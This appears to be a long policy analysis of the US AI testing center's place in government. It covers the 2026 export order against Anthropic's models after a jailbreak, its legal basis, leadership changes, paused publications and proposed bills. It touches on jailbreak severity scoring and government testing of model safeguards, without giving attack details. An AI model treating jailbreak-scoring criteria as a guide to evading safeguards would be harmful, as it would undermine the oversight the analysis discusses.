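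Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the most important measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials who believed it unlocked Mythos would have scored it high. The two sides would still have needed a test to settle that disagreement, but the scale would have made clear which test to run.

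### How much the testing mattered

The case for housing CAISI and BIS in one department is that it let a technical result end a control quickly. CAISI already knew Anthropic's models, and Lutnick oversaw both offices. Officials had told reporters that they lost trust in Anthropic because of the June 12 calls, so the company's own figures for its new classifier were unlikely to satisfy them, and they needed someone in government to check. Without a testing office, the order might have lasted for months.

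The sequence of events suggests that officials decided before they brought in the testers. They acted within about a day, based on warnings from companies and a review by the NSA. The only CAISI work that anyone has linked to the jailbreak is its test of the repair, and Anthropic is the source for the link between that test and the withdrawal.

Officials also had other reasons to lift the order. Allied governments were complaining that they had lost tools they used to defend their networks, and members of both parties were asking difficult questions. A long ban could have weakened confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic had also made the commitments that Lutnick emphasized in his letters. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, for users whom the government had approved by name, so its return probably had little to do with the new classifier. CAISI's test may well have been necessary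 for Fable 5's return, but it was not the only reason for it.

It is also unclear how much it mattered that CAISI and the export control office are in the same department. CAISI could test Fable 5 because of its agreement with Anthropic, which would have worked just as well if CAISI were in another department. The White House consulted the NSA before the Commerce Secretary issued the order, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Sharing a department does allow one Secretary to bring both offices into the same decision. Lutnick had that authority on June 12, but there is no sign that he used it.

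Of the export decisions so far, this is still the one most likely to have changed because of the center's evidence. If it did, the evidence loosened a control, as the Institute's findings would have done under the AI Diffusion Rule. The order concerned an American company's software, so it is weak evidence about whether CAISI has any influence on chip sales to China.

### Whether access to a model is an export

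The order was legally new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

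The order is lawful only if the regulations cover AI models and letting a person use one over the internet counts as an export. A risk involving Chinese or Russian military intelligence must also justify requiring a license for users such as an accountant in Canada.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its answers and on access to it. The weights are the easiest to control because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees at AI companies, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

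The order could also be read as controlling the models' answers. The regulations define "technology" broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory avoids the question of whether access to a model is an export, because the user plainly receives the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make.

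The government's position is weakest on the remaining question, access. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets a reply, without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. When BIS acted against Chinese companies' use of rented chips in November, it controlled exports of the chips instead of the rentals.

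Commerce's best argument is probably that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a Chinese company can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Anthropic has complained about distillation for years, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss this argument. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do. The regulations still exclude compiled programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, so the essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a release either.

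The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exception for software already distributed widely to the public. This argument seems less convincing, because customers could use Fable 5 but never received a copy they could pass on.

The order's worldwide scope is another problem. Mayer Brown says public reports of the models' capabilities lend some support to Lutnick's judgment of the risk, but it knows of no precedent for using these provisions to cover every foreign person in every country. The Trump administration had rejected the AI Diffusion Rule as too burdensome, even though the rule let foreigners use American models over the internet. Thirteen months later, the administration imposed a stricter limit on two models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier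 approach.

The order may also have a procedural weakness. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read section 4817 as requiring before Commerce controls an emerging technology. Kessler testified that is-informed letters don't need other departments' approval, which answers the question for section 744.22(b) but not clearly for section 4817.

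Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, but wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. People who commented on the text were more skeptical. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground." The order's legal basis was probably strongest where it stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from handling the weights. Those employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted on June 26.

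BIS had more conventional options. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau could have published a temporary control category describing the abilities that worried it, so that every developer would know the threshold. Someone would have had to measure those abilities to set the threshold, a natural job for CAISI. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, accepted that some models might warrant export limits but told CyberScoop that they needed "clear rules and consistent standards."

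### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It said the shutdown was doing "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to request an injunction against enforcing it.

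According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argues that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeds what the Export Control Reform Act allows. It also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials. The federal law behind most economic sanctions exempts such materials from regulation, largely to protect free speech, but this order was issued under a different statute, so that argument may not help much. The claim that Commerce exceeded its powers looks stronger, particularly because Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary court review of how agencies reach their decisions.

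Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the case. Judges often dismiss a lawsuit once the government withdraws the disputed action, though they can let the case proceed if the government seems likely to repeat it. To argue that it might, Legion could cite Kessler's testimony to the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order.

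## Who directs the center, June to December 2026

The voluntary process that Kessler urged companies to follow comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Trump gave the NSA, not CAISI, the main say over which models are powerful enough for the government to examine before release. By then White House officials were also becoming more involved in running CAISI.

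### The order of June 2

Trump had backed away from an earlier version of the executive order in May because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order he signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), bars using its section on powerful models to create a mandatory license or preclearance.

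That section has three lead agencies: the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. They had 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether an unfinished model meets that definition, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

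Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to selected banks and power companies on October 1. The government could start testing it as early as September 1, the maximum of 30 days ahead, and help choose the recipients. But the developer can skip the whole process.

NIST has a small part in this. The lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, while they design the tests and the framework. The NSA's director then makes the "determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, CISA and defense officials. Commerce is not on that list, and the order does not name CAISI or BIS.

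The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director determines the threshold or determines whether a particular model is over it. In a letter, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, interprets the sentence as also letting the NSA decide when to share test results with developers and researchers.

There are decent reasons for choosing the NSA. Its staff know a lot about hacking and can handle classified material, while CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The order covers only hacking, so it formally leaves CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons unchanged. The national cyber director's office was already discussing a similar idea in early May, a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

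CISA may not be able to contribute much. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, writes that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new reviews might build on the center's existing evaluations, because CAISI has so much of the government's expertise.

### Putting the order into effect

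The Congressional Research Service noted on July 9 that Trump had not defined a covered frontier model, provided new money, or made clear which organizations would do technical work such as building the hacking benchmark. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said CAISI would reportedly have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. By October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the center as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Outsiders can't easily tell how large that role is because the benchmarking is classified.

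In a national security memorandum he signed on June 5, Trump also told the Departments of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centers and AI technology. The AI Action Plan had given CAISI a joint lead on some of this work, but the Congressional Research Service does not mention the center in its description of the memorandum.

At the end of September, the heads of several large technology companies signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, which sets out four layers of safety controls. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding," according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). The center would be an obvious choice to check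 whether the companies keep their promises, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His removal is good evidence that the White House could already overrule Commerce on who ran the center.

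Chris Fall replaced Burns later that month. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to the Daily Signal. Commerce confirmed on July 20 that Fall had resigned, and told Axios that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be the center's acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was still doing both jobs in November.

Fall's departure is less clear than Burns's. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, first says that Fall resigned. Later, citing press reports, it says that the White House "abruptly ousted" both men. Both could be true, since officials sometimes resign when told to, but the firm evidence is only that he resigned.

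The lack of a permanent director probably matters more for the center's influence than for its daily testing. Two sources told Transformer in July that testing and research were continuing as before. The staff included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. But Raman also runs the rest of NIST, and an acting head is not in a strong position to argue with a cabinet secretary or the White House.

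### Ten million dollars

The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer puts the center's funding at about $15 million and says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

The two figures are consistent. Congress gives the center $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, adds $5 million a year. Eight times the $10 million from Congress is $80 million, and six times the $15 million total is $90 million, so the two comparisons put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

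The center's small budget also gives whoever sets its priorities a lot of influence over what it finds, because the center has to choose among testing American models before release, testing Chinese ones and writing guidance. Kratsios, the science adviser, told a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," according to FedScoop. He also said that government has trouble recruiting experts who could earn much more in the private sector. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money.

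### What the center stopped publishing

The claim that the administration silenced CAISI originated in Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which the Wall Street Journal published on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the June 2 order.

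In his letter of June 26, Budd asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He accepted that the NSA's expertise was important, but argued that open results help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and only sent a copy to Lutnick, so he apparently thought the White House controlled what a Commerce office could publish.

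Khanna wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to complain that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship. The AI Action Plan had directed the center to study this and publish its findings "as appropriate." Khanna gave Lutnick until September 1 to explain why officials had replaced the center's leaders and blocked its reports. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and why the center had removed documentation of its testing agreements with technology companies. Transformer reports that Commerce took a section about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website in May.

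In November the Associated Press wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research." That is too broad, because several publications came out after June. They make sense once they are separated by kind:

| Kind of publication | Earlier examples | After June 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of new American models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | None known; Anthropic itself described CAISI's tests of Fable 5 |
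| Abilities and safeguards of Chinese models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in September |
| Chinese models' agreement with party positions | DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | None in the latest evaluations, according to Khanna |
| Guidance on how to test | NIST's draft guidelines on misuse, 2024 | Draft guidance on measuring uplift, November |
| Benchmarks built with companies | None from the partnership with Scale AI | DualChem, which Scale AI published in October |

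The pause seems to have applied mainly to American models that companies let CAISI test, which the June 2 order also covers. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on July 17, two weeks before the order's 60-day deadline. So either the pause never covered Chinese models or officials made an exception for them.

The November guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a method rather than a particular model. The draft is open for comment until February 22. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model. One simple way to measure it is to give two groups the same task and let only one use the model. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The June dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak centered on a similar question about how much help a model adds.

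While the center was reportedly not publishing its own reviews, the public got a summary of leading models' behavior from one of its partners. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI, worked with the center to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got about half of the questions right on average. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

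The administration had some reason to hold back reviews of American models. A detailed report on a new model's hacking abilities might help attackers or reveal a company's secrets. Chinese open-weight models are already available for anyone to test, so a report on one gives away less. But Britain's institute makes some findings public. Transformer notes that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some too and asked the companies not to credit it, but readers of those documents can't tell.

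As a result, most of the center's recent published findings are about the weaknesses and progress of Chinese models. I think this is better evidence of a turn toward competition than any name change, though the center's unpublished testing may be more balanced. The missing censorship scores don't fit that explanation very well, because an administration that only wanted to embarrass China would have kept them. Officials may have dropped them to avoid friction while Trump was negotiating with Xi, or the center may have been short of staff and prioritized hacking, but there is no direct evidence for either.

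### The autumn renaming

Around the start of October, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other documents, except where a statute uses the older term. The center had taken its present name, CAISSI, by October 12.

This change probably has little to do with the center itself. The 2025 renaming came with new duties, but this time the center's mandate hardly changed, and the words "artificial intelligence" were disappearing across the government. Only the new word order, which puts "innovation" before "standards," might be significant.

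Trump made a more important change on October 4, when he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The three co-leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It also includes Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

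None of these officials comes from Commerce. In June, as David Sacks was stepping back from daily AI work, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Lutnick among the people running AI policy. By October, the President had given the coordinating job to Clayton, an intelligence official. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would lead discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, subjects normally far from an intelligence director's work.

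### Reporting to the White House

A week after Trump announced the Force, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, which would be about when the White House removed Burns. A White House official instead cited coordination problems with Commerce and a need to bring the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

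The Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported on November 8 that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. This may well be the arrangement The Information described, or a looser version of it. Neither outlet reported that the center had left NIST, and the November guidance still came from "NIST CAISSI."

Several people can therefore influence what the center tests and publishes:

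| Who | What they can decide | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, Secretary of Commerce | The center's priorities and whether it publishes | Authority over NIST |
| Arvind Raman, NIST director and acting head | Daily work, staff and publications | NIST's chain of command |
| Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, White House | Reportedly, what some or all of the center's senior officials work on | Lutnick's invitation and an informal arrangement |
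| The NSA's director | Which models count as covered frontier models | Executive Order 14409 |
| AI developers | Whether the center can test a model before release | Voluntary agreements |

If these people disagree, the White House probably wins in practice. Lutnick has the clearest legal authority over the center, but he serves at the President's pleasure, and the White House has already shown that it can remove the center's head. Developers can in effect block tests of their unreleased models. The center can test open-weight Chinese models without a company's permission, which may be another reason so many of its published findings are about them.

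### More weight or less independence

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The center's history supports the point about prominence. According to Transformer, CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but the testing and briefing seem to have had little effect on the order. People making such decisions would find it harder to overlook a testing office whose leaders work beside them.

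Britain's experience also supports closer ties. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer the institute has more influence across government than CAISI. Neither body has the power to regulate. But the British institute has much more money and its findings often become public, so its influence may not come from Leung's role as adviser.

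There is no sign yet that White House direction has brought the center more money. In November, the Associated Press still put its budget at $10 million. Kratsios can support a larger budget, but Congress has to approve it.

Critics worry that the White House could politicize the center's work, and that officials might change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could do this work in the public interest. The center was never as independent as the AP's description of it, an "independent division" of Commerce, suggests. It has always been under a Secretary who can direct it, and Lutnick had already exaggerated its DeepSeek results in 2025.

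No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. If Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to manage CAISI in April, they had that role when it published its GLM-5.2 assessment. That assessment praised a Chinese model in several respects, which an official trying to flatter American companies would not have done. Joint tests also offer protection, because British researchers would notice if their American colleagues changed a shared result. But joint tests don't help much with American models if the center publishes nothing about them.

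Officials are more likely to withhold results than to falsify them, and the pause on reviews and the missing censorship scores are already some evidence of this. Outsiders would also find a withheld result much harder to detect than a false number. Officials could let the staff write whatever they liked and publish only the results that suited the officials.

The critics also seem too focused on deference to industry. Cairncross took part in the effort to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. If he directs the center's senior staff the next time officials want to restrict a model, those staff may find it awkward to report that the model's safeguards are strong. Political pressure could make their findings too lenient or too harsh, depending on the company and the timing.

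### Consequences for the link with BIS

The argument for keeping the testers and the export bureau in one department depends on the Secretary being able to bring both into the same decision. If the center's senior officials answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, the Secretary in practice controls only the export bureau. A BIS official who wanted a Chinese model tested before deciding on a large chip sale might then need help from the White House, much as a State Department official would.

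Some control over exports has moved in the same direction, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access. The testers and the people writing chip rules may therefore both be close to the President now, but they work for different offices. Kratsios could connect them, since his office already helps with chip location checks and the American AI Exports Program. He might give the center better access to chip policy than Lutnick did.

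There is no sign of this yet. BIS did not mention the center when it announced the remote-access rule, five weeks after the reported plan to move its officials. Five weeks is not much time, and the drafting had started long before, so the rule is a weak test of the new arrangement.

If the Commerce official described the April invitation correctly, then on June 12 two of the three people managing CAISI, Lutnick and Cairncross, were trying to get Fable 5 withdrawn. They could have asked the center's staff to examine the jailbreak without going through another department or waiting for approval, but there is no public evidence that they did. Which officials oversee the center may therefore matter less than whether anyone has to consult it. Trump required the agencies building the hacking benchmark to consult NIST, so such a duty is easy to write, but no similar duty covers chip exports or export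 orders on AI models.

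## Proposals to change the center's place in government

Congress funds the center but has never passed a law creating it, so a Secretary of Commerce could probably close it about as easily as Lutnick renamed it. Several bills would make the center permanent. Others would add a regulator alongside it or have another department test models. Few of the bills deal with chips.

To compare the proposals, suppose an American exporter applies to sell 20,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. Under the current procedure, BIS refers the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and nobody has to ask the center what the buyer could do with the chips.

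### Keeping the center in NIST

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would write the center into law as part of NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice what the center gets from Congress now. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it so that members could settle the figure later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

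The bill would also let the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This would help with recruiting, though 15 people is not many for an office that tests both American and Chinese models.

The center would remain an adviser with no power to regulate, and the law would expire after five years. But the center's director would get a place in "any interagency process convened by the Executive Office of the President" on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

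The bill would have little effect on the Shanghai application, because officials review licenses in committees outside the White House and the director would not have to consult BIS. It could have a larger effect on chip rules. The National Security Council, which helped write the November rule on remote access, is part of the Executive Office. Under the bill, the center's director might have had a right to take part when officials chose the limit of 12 million units, although officials could still argue that a chip rule isn't "AI policy."

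Two other bills would authorize the center without moving it. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February. It would have the center develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu included the center in the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a broader bill from April.

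### A duty to advise BIS

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, comes closest to giving the center a formal duty to advise BIS. One of the center's 27 duties would be to advise the Secretary, the President and other agencies on the safety and security of advanced AI, including the implications for national security. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years and let the center charge fees to large developers and to the outside auditors it would license.

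Under this draft, the center could send BIS a memo estimating how many copies of the best Chinese models 20,000 H200s could run. BIS would not have to request the memo, wait for it or respond to it. A stronger version would require BIS to refer large chip applications to the center as well as to the three departments, and to explain in writing any decision that went against the center's advice. The center could review applications in the same 30 days as the departments, so this need not delay decisions.

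The proposal's success would depend on the center's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made this point about a different plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under that plan, the center would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline, so the institute argued that the requirement would bind only as far as the center had the people and tools to keep up. In license reviews, a reviewer that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection, so an overworked center would end up approving chip sales by default.

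### One office for models and chips

In December 2024, five senators led by the Republican Mitt Romney proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would create a single Commerce office with powers over both AI models and the computing they rely on. An under secretary for AI safety, subject to Senate confirmation, would run the office. The senators presented the bill as a defense against foreign misuse of American models, according to *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from Senator King's office.

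A developer would test a new model using an evaluation the office had designed and send in the results. The office would have up to 90 days to review them. If it found that the developer had not done enough about biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or hacking risks, the under secretary could prohibit the release. The developer would be entitled to an explanation and a second review, and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

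Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have to identify their foreign customers, who owns those customers, and where they would use the product. Owners of the largest data centers would have to report those facilities. BIS would keep its power over export licenses.

In the Shanghai case, the exporter would have to find out who owned the cloud company and report any sign of danger to the new office. That could be more useful than a model test when officials suspect that a buyer is a front, as some did with Megaspeed. But the senators required the safety office to coordinate with BIS without requiring BIS to consult it. A more practical link was the requirement that BIS lend the office at least one employee for a year or more, since a licensing officer who had worked with model reviewers would know whom to call.

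Romney's group introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024).

The idea of a Commerce regulator has since come back without the chips. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three current proposals, each of which would create a regulator in Commerce and let the government block dangerous models:

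- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, would place government testers inside AI companies. The center could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or the "inputs" to developing them. Most of the provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.
- **The MONITOR Act**, by Senator Adam Schiff, would require a license before a developer could release an advanced model.
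- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organizations to check models.

The "inputs" in the SAFE AI Act might include computing power, but Hashim and colleagues describe no role for any of the three regulators in chip exports. The Shanghai application would therefore proceed as it does now.

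These bills could loosen the connection between testing and BIS. The original *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have let the Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend a model, even one that a company used only internally. With that power, Lutnick would not have needed export law to stop Fable 5. BIS could then have gone back to controlling chips, and the center would have worked mainly with the new regulator.

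The July text says little about the office that would do the regulating. Its list of definitions introduces the under secretary for AI security as someone the Secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem. Without Senate confirmation, the under secretary would also have less standing to disagree with the Secretary than the one in Romney's bill.

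### Testing outside Commerce

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed assigning AI testing to the Department of Energy. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of the largest models to take part in a classified testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, but those that cooperated could release their models regardless of the test results.

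The Energy Department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including ways to monitor the use of AI hardware. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill gives the testers no role in chip licenses, but the Energy Department already has one. It makes its own recommendation on the Shanghai application and votes if the departments disagree. Its licensing staff could ask the testers for help during the 30-day review, so moving the tests out of Commerce might involve the testers more in chip decisions than they are now.

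The *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), from the office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, argued that the Department of Energy, through its national laboratories, had the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency and was the only one with the computing power to build and test advanced models. Luján, a Democrat whose state of New Mexico has two of the largest laboratories, wanted NIST and the department to build test facilities together.

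The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as do Romney's bill, the Great American AI draft and the July FRONTIER Act. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of that, and that even GPT-5 fell short. The Energy program might therefore have no duty to test the Chinese models that a chip licensing officer would want to know about. The threshold would also be hard to lower, because the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a joint resolution of Congress to change it, and the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary only raise it. Obernolte's bill for the center seems better on this point, because it lets the center decide which models to cover based on what they can do.

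The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditing firms and assign them to developers, so that no company could pick a friendly one (Garcia and Siegel Singh, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, 2026). Developers that opted in would fund the clearinghouse through fees. The auditors could have given Lutnick a second opinion on Fable 5's safeguards, but they would be of little help on chip exports to Shanghai, since Chinese developers are unlikely to opt in.

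Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. If so, moving the center to another part of the government would not protect it much from political pressure. The same would apply to the Department of Artificial Intelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in a bill to ban superintelligence (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)).

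| Proposal | Money | Status in December 2026 | Testers' part in the Shanghai license |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | $20 million a year | Approved by a House committee | None |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | $100 million a year, plus fees | Draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act | Could send advice |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney) | $50 million in total | Defunct | Would receive reports on the buyer |
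| SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts | No figures in Hashim and colleagues | Not yet passed; SAFE is a discussion draft | None described |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | None specified | Referred to a Senate committee in 2025 | Indirect, through Energy's recommendation and vote |
| Evaluation clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Fees from developers that opt in | Think-tank proposal | None |

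### Arguments about sharing a department

Supporters of keeping the center in the Commerce Department can argue that the center knows how good Chinese models are, and BIS knows something about which chips their developers have bought. Together they could estimate how much computing power was used to produce a given model. Two offices in the same department can probably share confidential files more easily than offices in different departments.

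But they have had since 2023 to do this and have shown almost no public sign of it. Supporters could fairly say that nobody required it, but a requirement would also work across departments, since Trump's June order makes three agencies outside Commerce consult NIST. Sharing a department seems to make cooperation easier for people who already want it, without giving others much reason to start.

Speed is a better argument, because one Secretary can settle a disagreement between two offices in an afternoon, while a dispute between departments can go up to the President. Lutnick's quick order on Anthropic's models shows this advantage, though critics can reply that it left hardly any time to test the jailbreak. Speed matters less for chip licenses, which already take weeks.

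The main argument against keeping the center in Commerce is that the department exists to promote trade. The Secretary who would receive a warning about the Shanghai sale also runs a program to sell American AI abroad, and has defended chip sales on television. Moving the center would not remove this conflict, because he would still oversee BIS, and the only change would be that the warning came from someone he could not overrule.

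Other departments also have interests that could bias their judgment of AI models. A 2024 bill would have given the Energy Department $2.4 billion a year for five years, both to develop advanced AI and to evaluate its risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The department's testers might have had to criticize models built by their colleagues. The NSA had wanted controls on Anthropic's models before it judged the jailbreak.

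Dividing the roles may therefore matter more than choosing the right department. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for powerful models and decide which models meet it. Liu would use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI companies, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

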